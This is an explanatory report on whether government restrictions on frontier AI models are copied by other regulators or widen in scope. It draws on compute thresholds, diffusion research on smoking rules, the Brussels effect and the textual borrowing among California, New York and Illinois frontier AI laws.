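# Whether restrictions on frontier AI models spread, and whether narrower definitions limit the spread

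## What counts as a restriction, a precedent and spread

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build such models. A model that writes good code can also find flaws in other people's code, and some researchers expect future models to help amateurs make biological weapons. Governments have therefore begun to treat the most capable models as a separate category. An American executive order of October 2023 required their developers to report to the government. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models for eighteen days, and in October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed to ban or license the export of a range of AI technologies.

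After one government restricts a model, other governments may copy the rule, and the first may widen it. It is hard to say how often either happens unless the terms are clear, because people use "precedent" to mean quite different things and "spread" to mean at least two things.

### The frontier and training compute

Which models count as frontier changes over time, and one that led the field three years ago may be ordinary today. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early attempt at a definition, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They wrote "could" deliberately, because many of the safeguards they proposed begin before anyone knows what a model can do. They conceded that the definition was too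 loose for a regulator to apply.

Lawmakers have often used a number instead, the model's training compute. A model is, in effect, a very long list of numbers, and training adjusts them through repeated calculation over a large body of text and other data until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, with each addition or multiplication counted as one. The usual unit is FLOP (floating-point operations), which measures a total rather than a speed. For example, ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without a break, would take 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, to reach 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

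California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also counts any later fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, towards the total. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" above 10^25 operations, a threshold ten times lower. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore above the European threshold but below the Californian one. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, such thresholds are appealing because capability tends to rise with compute and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. Their weakness is that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, and capability is an imperfect proxy for risk.

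### Restrictions and duties to disclose

A restriction bans, suspends or requires a licence for the development, release or use of a model. A ban forbids the activity outright, and a suspension temporarily halts something previously allowed. A licence requirement forbids the activity until an official gives permission. Under a duty to publish or report, by contrast, the developer may go ahead once it has truthfully disclosed the required information, whatever the official thinks of the model.

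SB 53 is an example of a disclosure duty. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is an example of a restriction. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any export or transfer of the models, which included access by any foreign person, even an Anthropic employee. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The order was formally a licence requirement, but its immediate effect was a suspension because it applied at once and nobody yet held a licence.

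One announcement can contain both kinds of rule. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports 40 proposed additions to China's catalogue of controlled technology exports, most of them aimed at parts of the AI industry. Fourteen would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence. All 40 are still in draft, but in the meantime exporters must register any such export in advance, a requirement that took effect immediately.

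The voluntary review that an American executive order set up in June 2026 is harder to classify. It lets the government examine a new model for up to 30 days, and the order expressly states that it does not create a mandatory licence. But HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's note, cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model and to start with a smaller group of customers. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the resulting framework voluntary in name only. A reasonable test is whether a developer that refuses faces any consequences. If it faces none, the review is not a restriction. The American case is less clear. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's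 task force on advanced AI, has said the government would likely impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". The review is best counted separately, as a request that could lead to a restriction if a developer refuses.

Disclosure and restriction are also less separate than they seem. Anderljung and colleagues proposed registration and reporting partly so that regulators would know enough to choose the right targets, and listed licensing of deployment, and perhaps of development, among the possible means of enforcement. Someone who worries about restrictions therefore has some reason to watch disclosure laws too. Still, the spread of disclosure laws is not itself the spread of restrictions, since a government can collect reports for decades without blocking anything.

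### Legal precedent and policy precedent

Precedent is binding in common-law courts. Under the strong form of the doctrine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes it, later courts must follow an earlier decision even if they think it was wrong, unless they have the power to overrule it or can point to a relevant difference in the facts. Schauer's *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* distinguishes this from analogy, which decision-makers use to reach the best decision now, whereas they must follow a binding precedent even against their own judgment.

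When a government restricts an AI model, it makes the next restriction easier, more normal or more defensible. Later officials don't have to repeat the restriction and foreign governments don't have to take any notice of it, so people who say the government has "set a precedent" rarely mean a binding one. But the lawyers have already found a statute to support the next restriction, and there is a letter to adapt. The second order shocks the public less than the first, and the official who signs it can say that a predecessor did the same. Legal scholars have a few names for precedents that work somewhat like this. Gerhardt (2006), in *Non-Judicial Precedent*, gives the example of presidential signing statements, which are merely persuasive for Congress and later presidents. *Precedent as Permission*, an article in the Texas Law Review, discusses what would follow if even judges were permitted,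 but never required, to follow a precedent. The article is about courts, but "permission" describes a policy precedent rather well.

*Political Stare Decisis*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law, argues that past decisions can constrain officials who disagree with them, either because the decisions are evidence of a norm or because the institution has a general norm of respecting its past decisions. Political precedents usually build up slowly, over several events, and officials can drop them without notice or explanation. The article's example is Mitch McConnell. As Senate majority leader, he cited a precedent against filling a Supreme Court seat in a president's last year when he blocked Barack Obama's nominee, then ignored it less than four years later for Donald Trump's. But a political precedent is sometimes harder to drop than a judicial one, because it has become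 so familiar that it survives reasons that would have led a court to overrule it.

On this account, a single order is a weak precedent, and a second and third would matter more than the first. But the precedent may still stand after the order is withdrawn. The Commerce Department ended its June order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026), yet in his remark Michael still treats export controls as a tool that could be used again.

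It can also be unclear how broadly a precedent applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and who won her case against the manufacturer. One could read the decision as a rule about drinks, about consumables, or about any article that can injure people if someone makes it carelessly. The judges' reasoning usually favours one reading, but a government order may come with no reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A later official could thus read it as a precedent about models with a known weakness in their safeguards, about models good at finding software flaws, or about any model that worries the government. A written, narrow category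 might therefore limit what follows from a restriction, though nothing obliges the next official to respect it.

### Copying, scope growth and two ways to count

Spread covers two processes. The first is copying between regulators, meaning any public bodies that can bind developers. Political scientists call this policy diffusion, in which one government's adoption of a rule changes the chance that another adopts it. The second is scope growth, in which a rule comes to cover more within the jurisdiction that made it. A regulator may widen the rule deliberately, or the rule may cover more without any change in its wording, as when computing becomes cheaper and more models pass a fixed threshold.

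*Disentangling Diffusion* (Witmer and Boehmke, 2004) gives evidence that copying and growth can have different causes. It studies agreements between American states and Indian nations that allow casinos on tribal land, and counts each state's first agreement separately from later ones. Learning from nearby states affected whether a state signed a first agreement but not how many more it signed, while economic competition affected both. Casino agreements are very different from AI restrictions, and they are permissions that bring in money, so the finding may well not apply to security restrictions. But it is a reason not to assume that whatever slows copying will also slow growth.

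Timing alone cannot show that one government copied another. China's draft appeared four months after the American order, and both concern exports of AI. One government may have imitated or responded to the other, or both may have reacted independently to the same event, such as the arrival of models that can carry out serious cyberattacks. China's draft also follows an older practice. According to ChinaTalk, the commerce ministry has added to the catalogue regularly since 2001 and uses it to gain leverage over other countries.

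Restrictions spread through copying, when more regulators adopt a rule, and through scope growth, when each rule covers more models. The number of regulators with a rule and the number of models each rule covers can move in opposite directions. Suppose five regulators each restrict 40 models, which makes 200 cases of a regulator restricting a model. If ten regulators later restrict six models each, there are 60 cases. The number of regulators with a restriction has doubled, but the number of cases has fallen by 70 per cent.

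Narrowing a rule may itself attract adopters. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill, and the legislature then passed SB 53, which a California State Assembly committee analysis describes as "much narrower than its predecessor". The two bills differed in both what they required and whom they covered, so the case is suggestive at most. In the invented example, the narrow rule would need 34 adopters before it produced more pairs than the broad one. It could pass the broad rule sooner if its scope grew. If the ten regulators each let their rule grow from 6 models to 21, the total would reach 210 pairs with no new adopters.

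Pairs are a crude unit because the 60 pairs might be the same six models restricted in ten places or sixty different models restricted in one place each, and these are very different situations for developers. Regulators also differ in power. The Commerce Department has authority over Anthropic itself, and its order took two models away from customers everywhere, which a small importing country could not have done. Still, anyone who claims that restrictions are spreading ought to say which of the two numbers has gone up.

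### Three questions, and who needs the answers

The dispute over AI restrictions turns on three questions of fact:

1. Do other regulators copy restrictions on frontier models?
2. Do restrictions grow after a regulator has made them?
3. Does a narrower restricted category reduce copying or growth, at an acceptable cost in enforcement?

The third question includes its last clause because rules with narrow categories can be hard to enforce. A regulator can check a compute total fairly easily, but a rule that covers only models with one dangerous ability requires someone to test for it and gives developers a reason to dispute the result.

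People who want restrictions often want other governments to copy them, because a dangerous model that one country blocks may still be on sale in the next. Anderljung and colleagues argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and that government would have to intervene, though they also warned against overregulation. Lawmakers also sometimes hope that others will copy their rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Governor Gavin Newsom presented his state's disclosure law as a blueprint for others. If narrow rules spread further than broad ones, supporters of restrictions have an interest in drafting narrowly, but if those rules are easy to evade, many governments may adopt them and get little protection.

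People who fear restrictions often make a slippery-slope argument, that one should refuse an acceptable first step because it makes an unacceptable later one more likely. The Cato Institute, for example, argues that because no statute or published threshold limits what the American executive may do to an AI company, this administration or a later one could punish a developer for models it considers "too woke" or biased. The strength of the slippery-slope argument depends largely on the second and third questions. An opponent of broad controls could accept a clear, narrow category without conceding much if that category holds over time, but is right to fight the first step if categories widen however they are drafted.

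In June, Anthropic objected that the government's standard, applied across the industry, would essentially halt all new releases, but in the same statement it supported a statutory power to block unsafe ones. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that the company repeated its support for such a power in a letter to Newsom on 15 October 2026, proposing that the government should have to ask a court to block a release. By then, House members had introduced a bill to let officials order the shutdown of models that endanger life or the economy. A bipartisan group of senators had also discussed a power to block releases, subject to challenge in federal court, but Congress left for its pre-election break before their proposal went any further.

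## How one government's rule reaches another

When two governments restrict the same kind of model a few months apart, the second may have acted because of the first. Its officials may have studied the earlier restriction and liked the results (learning), or they may have already wanted one but feared losing business if they acted alone (competition). They may have wanted to keep up with a country they admire (emulation), or a stronger government may have pressured them (coercion). *Transnational diffusion*, a survey of research on how policies spread, uses these four categories, though other authors call emulation "imitation". The second government may also have acted for its own reasons, which is often hard to distinguish from the other cases.

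### Smoking rules in 675 American cities

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, measured all four mechanisms between 1975 and 2000 in the 675 American cities with at least 50,000 people. They recorded when each city first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. In any one year, a city that lacked one of these rules had about a 1.5 per cent chance of adopting it.

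The study is observational. It compares cities whose neighbours had acted with cities whose neighbours had not, after adjusting for income, education, size, the state's smoking rate and other things that make nearby cities alike. It reports results as odds, the chance that a city adopts divided by the chance that it doesn't. When the chance is as low as 1.5 per cent, doubling the odds nearly doubles the chance.

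Governments learn from each other when officials adopt a rule because they see that it worked elsewhere, or decide against it because they see that it failed. Shipan and Volden could not observe whether each city's smoking rule succeeded, so they measured the opportunity to learn as the share of the state's population already living under such a rule. Taken on its own, each rise of ten percentage points in that share went with 49 per cent higher odds of adoption. The measure is reasonable for smoking rules, because few cities repealed them and health researchers found that they worked.

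Proven effectiveness would be a poor measure for AI restrictions, because officials may wait a long time to find out whether a restriction prevented anything. The American order on Anthropic's models lasted eighteen days, and a ban that prevents a catastrophe looks, from outside, the same as a ban on a model that was never dangerous. Officials can find out fairly quickly what a restriction costs and whether it survives politically.

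Economic competition affects adoption when officials expect a rule to send business to their neighbours. A town that bans smoking in restaurants, for example, may lose diners to the next town. For each city, Shipan and Volden divided the total population of the cities within ten miles that lacked the rule by the city's own population. A small town beside a city five times its size scores 5 if neither has the rule, while the city scores 0.2. A rise of one standard deviation in this score went with a third lower odds of adoption, so competition held cities back until their neighbours acted. The effect was stronger for indoor smoking rules than for rules on selling cigarettes to the young, which cost restaurants nothing.

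A country that fears losing AI developers might hesitate in the same way, and it might act once its rivals had. But Bradford (2014) notes in *Exporting Standards* that fewer businesses have moved to countries with lax pollution rules than critics of globalisation predicted. Officials may well fear more relocation than actually happens, though that fear is enough to make them hold back.

A government imitates when it copies another because of who that government is, without considering how the rule worked. Shipan and Volden measured imitation by whether the nearest larger city in the same state already had the rule. On its own, this roughly tripled a city's odds of adopting the rule, but the estimated effect fell by more than half once they included the other mechanisms, mostly because of learning. A study that counted only neighbours would have missed that much of the apparent imitation was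 probably cities learning from other cities as well as the larger neighbour.

In this study, state coercion reduced adoption by cities. A state law on the same subject was associated with 26 per cent lower odds that a city would pass its own, and a state law that expressly forbade local rules was associated with 94 per cent lower odds. Coercion can also increase adoption, as when the threat of losing federal highway money led American states to raise their drinking ages. A ban can even prompt the rules it is meant to prevent. North Carolina gave its localities three months to act before a ban on new local smoking rules took effect, and they passed 89 in that time, compared with 16 in all the years before.

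The imitation effect was also shorter-lived than the learning and competition effects. When Shipan and Volden replaced each measure with its value from two years earlier, the imitation effect fell by almost half and became hard to distinguish from zero, while the other two each fell by less than a quarter.

City size mattered for everything except coercion, to which large cities were as vulnerable as small ones:

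- **Learning** was stronger in large cities. Each additional percentage point of the state's population under a rule raised the odds by 3.2 per cent in a city of 50,000 and by 4.7 per cent in a city of 500,000.
- **Competition** from a neighbour of equal size stopped mattering at a population of about 147,000.
- **Imitation** raised the odds by 59 per cent in a city of 50,000 and by 34 per cent in a city of 500,000, and it vanished at about 1.2 million.

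If countries behave like cities, small ones would imitate an American or European restriction soon or not at all, and large ones would give more attention to evidence. The comparison is doubtful because the cities share a constitution and mostly a language, and the study looked for influence only within state borders.

Rules can also spread from lower levels of government to higher ones. In *Bottom-Up Federalism*, Shipan and Volden (2006) studied whether local smoking rules made a state law more likely, through a snowball effect, or less likely, by relieving the pressure for one. They found that states with more professional legislatures were better at learning from local rules. State AI laws in the United States raise the same question, since they could either prompt a federal law or make Congress see less need for one.

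### Rules that travel through the market

A strict rule can change what companies sell abroad even if no foreign government adopts it. A company that has to meet a strict standard in one large market may find it cheaper to make everything to that standard. Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, because the European Union is the main source of such rules. The effect is de facto when companies voluntarily apply the rule elsewhere, and de jure when other governments write it into law. The de facto effect may lead to the de jure one, since a company that already complies has a reason to lobby its own government to impose the same costs on its domestic rivals.

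Bradford sets five conditions for the de facto effect:

1. The jurisdiction has a large domestic market.
2. It has the capacity to write and enforce rules.
3. It is willing to make them strict.
4. The rules fall on something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, as opposed to capital.
5. Production is hard to divide, so that law, technology or cost stops a company from keeping a separate version for each market.

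In an interview with the Revue Européenne du Droit, Bradford described the conditions as cumulative, so a rule that fails one of them should not spread in this way.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the EU's AI Act while it was still a draft. They treat the last condition as a comparison of profits. In simplified form, a company that stays in the European market will sell the compliant version elsewhere too if

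R_c − v > R_n − d

Here R_c and R_n are what the compliant and non-compliant versions would earn outside Europe, v is the extra cost of complying there, and d is the cost of keeping a second version. That cost depends on how early in development the two versions must diverge. Tesla cut back its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged, so d was small. A rule about training data could force an AI company to train a second model from scratch, which would make d very large.

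An outright ban on a model leaves the company no compliant version to sell, so R_c is zero and there is no second version to pay for. The inequality then fails whenever the model earns anything abroad. A ban on sale in a large market may meet the first four of Bradford's conditions and still fail the fifth, because the company can block local users and keep selling elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore thought that the Act's prohibitions were unlikely to spread through the market, although they might make the banned practices less respectable in other countries. Those prohibitions covered uses such as social scoring, mostly by governments, rather than whole models, but a company can withdraw a model from one market like any other product.

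Disclosure duties can meet the conditions on market size, capacity and immobile consumers, but they are not very strict, and whether they meet the fifth condition depends on what the company has to disclose. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a very weak effect from a duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, because a company can show the notice only to Europeans. With v and d both close to zero, the company's choice to show it elsewhere depends on whether customers there see the notice as a mark of quality.

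A published safety report, like those California's SB 53 requires, is harder to divide because anyone in the world can read it online, so it meets the fifth condition almost automatically. A confidential incident report to a state agency does not meet that condition, and other governments have to ask for their own reports to get the information.

Restrictions that a company can satisfy by changing the model fall somewhere between bans and disclosure duties in how easily they spread. If a licence requires the developer to remove a dangerous ability, and only retraining will do it, the developer may well sell the safer model everywhere, so the licence could spread through the market where a flat ban would not. If a filter is enough, the developer can turn it on only where the licence applies.

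The Brussels effect relies on a government's control over access to buyers. A government that controls the developer can reach customers abroad without it. For example, the June order on Anthropic's models affected customers in countries that had made no rule, but it didn't add to the number of governments with a restriction.

The record of the Brussels effect outside AI is mixed. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, the EU's rules on chemicals spread through a highly globalised industry, but its rules on metals did not, because most metal firms sell within one region. They also cite a finding that 58 per cent of popular websites offered American users the rights both to erase their data and to take it elsewhere, as the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires for Europeans. But they found only one EU regulation, an environmental auditing scheme, that foreign governments had demonstrably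 adopted because companies already complying with it lobbied for it. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* likewise attributes foreign legislatures' adoption of GDPR rules to direct emulation rather than to Bradford's market effect.

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicts only a limited Brussels effect from the Act, and *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* considers it too early to judge from evidence. Siegmann and Anderljung were more confident, at least about parts of the Act. They thought other governments might adopt it directly as a blueprint, most likely in places smaller than the United States and China that value compatibility with EU rules and have no large AI companies to object. This agrees with the smoking study, in which the smaller cities were the ones that imitated.

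### Shared advisers, drafters and companies

Two laws may also resemble each other because the same people worked on both. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders for advice, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Its writers came mostly from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The draft's outside reviewers included Markus Anderljung, who had co-written both the early proposal for frontier AI regulation and the study of the Brussels effect, and Yoshua Bengio, of the Mila institute in Quebec.

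Bommasani and colleagues note that legislators in New York and Illinois were considering bills that both aimed to make frontier companies publish safety protocols and undergo annual audits. They recommend that states harmonise their rules to spare developers the cost of complying with several sets. An adviser who gives that recommendation in several capitals can spread a rule from one to another, even if the legislators never read each other's bills.

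Companies also promote the same rules to more than one government. Siegmann and Anderljung mention large technology firms that argued for an American equivalent of the GDPR once they had to comply with it. Anthropic has proposed a power to block unsafe models to both the federal government and California. Rules can also spread through international negotiations. *Brussels Side-Effect* describes how the EU tried to model the Council of Europe's AI convention on its own AI Act.

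When one adviser persuades two governments to adopt similar laws, this counts as diffusion only if the first law made the second more likely. It did if the second government agreed because the adviser could point to a law already in force. If the adviser would have persuaded both governments anyway, the laws only share a common cause. The texts of the two laws might be identical in either case.

### How researchers measure copying

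The usual tool is an event-history model, which is what Shipan and Volden used. The data have one row for each government in each year. The outcome is 0 until the government adopts the rule and 1 in the year it does, after which the government drops out, since it can't adopt for the first time again. The researcher then estimates how the yearly chance of adoption depends on the government's own features and on what others have already done. A very simple version is

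p = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + bN)))

where p is the chance that a government adopts this year and N is the number of earlier adopters. The term a stands for everything that inclines the government to act regardless of others, and b for the pull of each earlier adopter. If b is zero, nobody is copying.

Another approach is to compare the texts of the laws. Long identical passages, a shared unusual definition or a repeated drafting mistake all suggest that one drafter worked from the other's law or that both used a common source. This is good evidence of contact but weaker evidence of influence, because a government that has already decided to legislate may borrow text to save time. Comparing texts can also miss influence, since officials can take an idea from abroad and write it in new words.

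One government's rule may change the debate elsewhere before it changes the law there, so researchers can also look for influence in the debate. *Policy Diffusion*, a study of how Americans discussed smoking restrictions, found that some of the ways people in a state described the restrictions depended on how many of the states it tended to follow had already adopted them.

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares 17 registers and inventories of the AI systems that governments themselves use, together covering 72 countries, by which of 23 kinds of information each one collects. It found no sign that registers begun within two years of each other were more alike than those further apart. These registers are disclosure tools and have little to do with frontier models, so the result is weak evidence about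 restrictions. But the paper's caution applies to restrictions too. Similar rules can come from similar administrative problems, so showing that one government copied another requires evidence of a link, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance, a shared professional network or the officials' own account of what they did.

### When a common shock looks like copying

A common shock is an event that prompts several governments to act at once. Siegmann and Anderljung concede in a footnote that it is hard to distinguish a country that followed the EU from one that responded to the same need.

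Suppose a = −4 and b = 0.5. With no earlier adopters to copy, a government's chance of adopting in a given year is 1/(1 + e^4), or 1.8 per cent. With four earlier adopters, a + bN rises to −2 and the chance becomes 1/(1 + e^2), or 11.9 per cent, which is more than six times as high.

Suppose instead that nobody copies, so b = 0. A model carries out a serious cyberattack, which makes every government more worried and raises a from −4 to −2. The chance is again 11.9 per cent. Four governments may already have a rule, but they don't influence the others. Someone who saw only the number of adopters and the rate of new adoptions could not tell the two cases apart.

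If the shock lasts, the two explanations later predict different numbers of adoptions. Suppose four of 20 governments have adopted a restriction. Under either explanation, about two of the other 16 would be expected to adopt in the next year. If exactly two do, six governments will have adopted. With copying, each of the remaining 14 would then have a 26.9 per cent chance of adopting in the following year, for an expected 3.8 further adoptions. Without copying, the chance would stay at 11.9 per cent, for an expected 1.7. Chance could easily hide this difference. The probability of exactly three further adoptions is 23 per cent with copying and 15 per cent without, so seeing three would hardly favour one explanation over the other.

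Shipan and Volden could do better because they had more than 30,000 observations and because their cities faced different numbers of earlier adopters in the same year. They gave each year its own term in the model, in effect its own a, which absorbed any shock that hit the whole country. They could then compare cities in states where many others had acted with cities in states where few had. Shocks that hit only one region are harder to remove, so the adjustments for local income, education and politics matter.

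Frontier AI restrictions offer neither advantage. There are few of them, and every government can see the same ones, so N is the same for everybody in a given year. A researcher therefore cannot distinguish a rise in N from a rise in a. To separate them, the researcher would need to measure how closely each government is tied to the earlier adopters, for example through trade or shared advisers, and check whether the closely tied ones adopted restrictions first. If governments with no such ties adopted them just as fast, a common shock would be the better explanation.

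A cluster of AI rules is therefore weak evidence of copying by itself. The American order of June 2026 and the Chinese draft of October are only two cases, too few for a statistical model. Dated documents would be more useful. An explanatory note that cites the foreign rule is evidence of copying. A draft that predates the foreign rule is evidence against it, as is a rule that responds to a domestic incident in its own terms.

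Both explanations can also be true of the same cluster. A serious incident may convince ten governments that they must act within weeks, and most of them may then copy whatever text already exists. In that case the incident would determine how many governments act, but the first government's definition of the restricted category could still determine which models they restrict.

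## Which AI rules have been copied so far

American states have copied one another's frontier AI laws, in places word for word. Those laws mainly require disclosure, and there is less evidence that outright restrictions have been copied. Several governments have blocked the same chatbot within weeks of each other, but mostly under existing laws and after events that all of them could see.

### The path of the 10^26 threshold

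Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, introduced a threshold of 10^26 operations into American policy. A developer that trained a model with more operations than that had to report to the federal government. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, but California's legislature had already used the same threshold in a bill.

State senator Scott Wiener wrote that bill, SB 1047. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covers fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Before training a model, the developer needed protections against theft and misuse, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model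 down. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and had to hire an outside auditor every year.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes his veto message.

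Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the training-cost test. Instead, it places most of the duties on "large" frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York later adopted the same definition. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. An earlier version of the act used SB 1047's two tests, compute and cost, and also covered distilled models, which developers train on the output of a larger model, if they cost at least $5 million. CSIS suspects that DeepSeek's R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model, prompted the addition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 but negotiated a replacement for most of it, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE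 Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The text of the amendment from the New York State Senate replaces the original article with one that uses California's definition of a frontier model, including the rule that later fine-tuning counts towards the compute total.

Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* both describe the act as modelled on the Californian and New York laws. They date the signature to 6 July and 7 July respectively.

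In Massachusetts, a joint legislative committee filed *Senate No. 2630* (2025) nine days after Newsom signed California's SB 53. The bill replaced an earlier one on AI and safety, and CSIS reports that it uses California's compute and revenue tests. A later House proposal, *Amendment #166 to H5562*, has the same title as the Californian law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. By 23 July 2026, an economic development bill included a chapter on frontier AI, and *Senate No. 3224* (2026) records a senator's attempt to add a duty to publish risk reports.

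Unlike the others, Michigan's pending bill, HB 4668, sets its thresholds in dollars rather than operations. It covers models that cost over $5 million in compute if the developer spent over $100 million on models in the previous year. CSIS again sees R1 as the likely target.

The European Union was drafting its AI Act when Biden signed his order. CSIS says the order's threshold of 10^26 operations became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who settled on 10^25. If so, the EU copied the American method but chose a lower number. CSIS cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, that by May 2026 three models had passed 10^26 operations and around fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the European threshold caught about six times as many models as the American one.

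Two states followed California's law within about ten months, while CSIS counts hundreds of AI bills introduced by states in a few years.

### Signs of copying in the wording

The three state laws define a catastrophic risk in nearly identical words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Serious injuries count toward the 50, though summaries often shorten the threshold to "50 deaths". The model must also cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

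Legislators could easily have chosen other numbers. SB 1047 had used "mass casualties" or $500 million, and according to CSIS the other bills had used 100 deaths until the final text of SB 53 lowered the figure to 50. New York, Illinois and Massachusetts then also changed to 50. It is very unlikely that they all chose the same two figures and the same three kinds of harm independently. The New York amendment also repeats some of California's legislative findings, including that the major developers already publish safety frameworks but not all developers disclose enough.

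Illinois copied from New York too. Both laws forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement. Both require a privately held company to list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, and a publicly traded one to list only owners of 50 per cent or more. Both also set out the consequences for a person who operates a "large frontier model" without filing. Neither text defines that term, only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", which someone in New York seems to have combined by mistake. The same mistake appears in an intermediate version of the Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is very strong evidence of copying.

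Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York does. Parts of the Illinois audit clause closely follow SB 1047, which was vetoed. Both texts require the auditor to assess the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" and the lead auditor to sign. Illinois may have taken the words from an intermediate draft of RAISE or SB 53, because CSIS reports that both bills included outside evaluations at some point before legislators removed them.

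All this shows that the states copied text, but it is much weaker evidence that California's example made them legislate. New York's legislature had passed its bill before SB 53 became law, and Bommasani and colleagues had noted by June 2025 that legislators in New York and Illinois were considering frontier AI bills. California's law probably had more effect on the content of New York's law than on whether New York enacted one.

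Copying California's act also made New York's law lighter. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the final version closely follows California's act and reduced developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendment delayed enforcement until January 2027. A company that already has to comply with one state's law has good reason to ask the next state for the same one, especially if the first law is mild.

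### What the other states left out

Later laws dropped two provisions of SB 1047. The first required a developer to be able to promptly stop training a covered model, and to stop every copy and derivative under its control. The developer's written protocol had to describe when it would order a shutdown. The bill did not give the state its own means of shutting models down. CSIS finds no shutdown duty in the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan.

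The second was SB 1047's real restriction, a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It spread briefly. CSIS reports that an earlier version of RAISE would also have stopped developers from deploying high-risk models. Legislators removed that provision from the final version.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
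|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed 2024 | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025, replaced March 2026 | Signed July 2026 |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Model threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
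| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut down | Yes | No | No | No |

New York's filing requirement works as a registration duty, and Illinois copied it as one. It resembles a licence in that a large developer may not operate without a current statement, but the statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, and the section sets no conditions on what the model can do.

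Some secondary accounts, including one from CSIS, wrongly describe SB 53 and RAISE as covering only developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Under the text of SB 53 published by AGORA, any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic transparency report, report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and send the state regular reports on risks from their internal use of models. The California State Assembly's analysis of late changes to the bill confirms that smaller frontier developers must publish a less stringent report.

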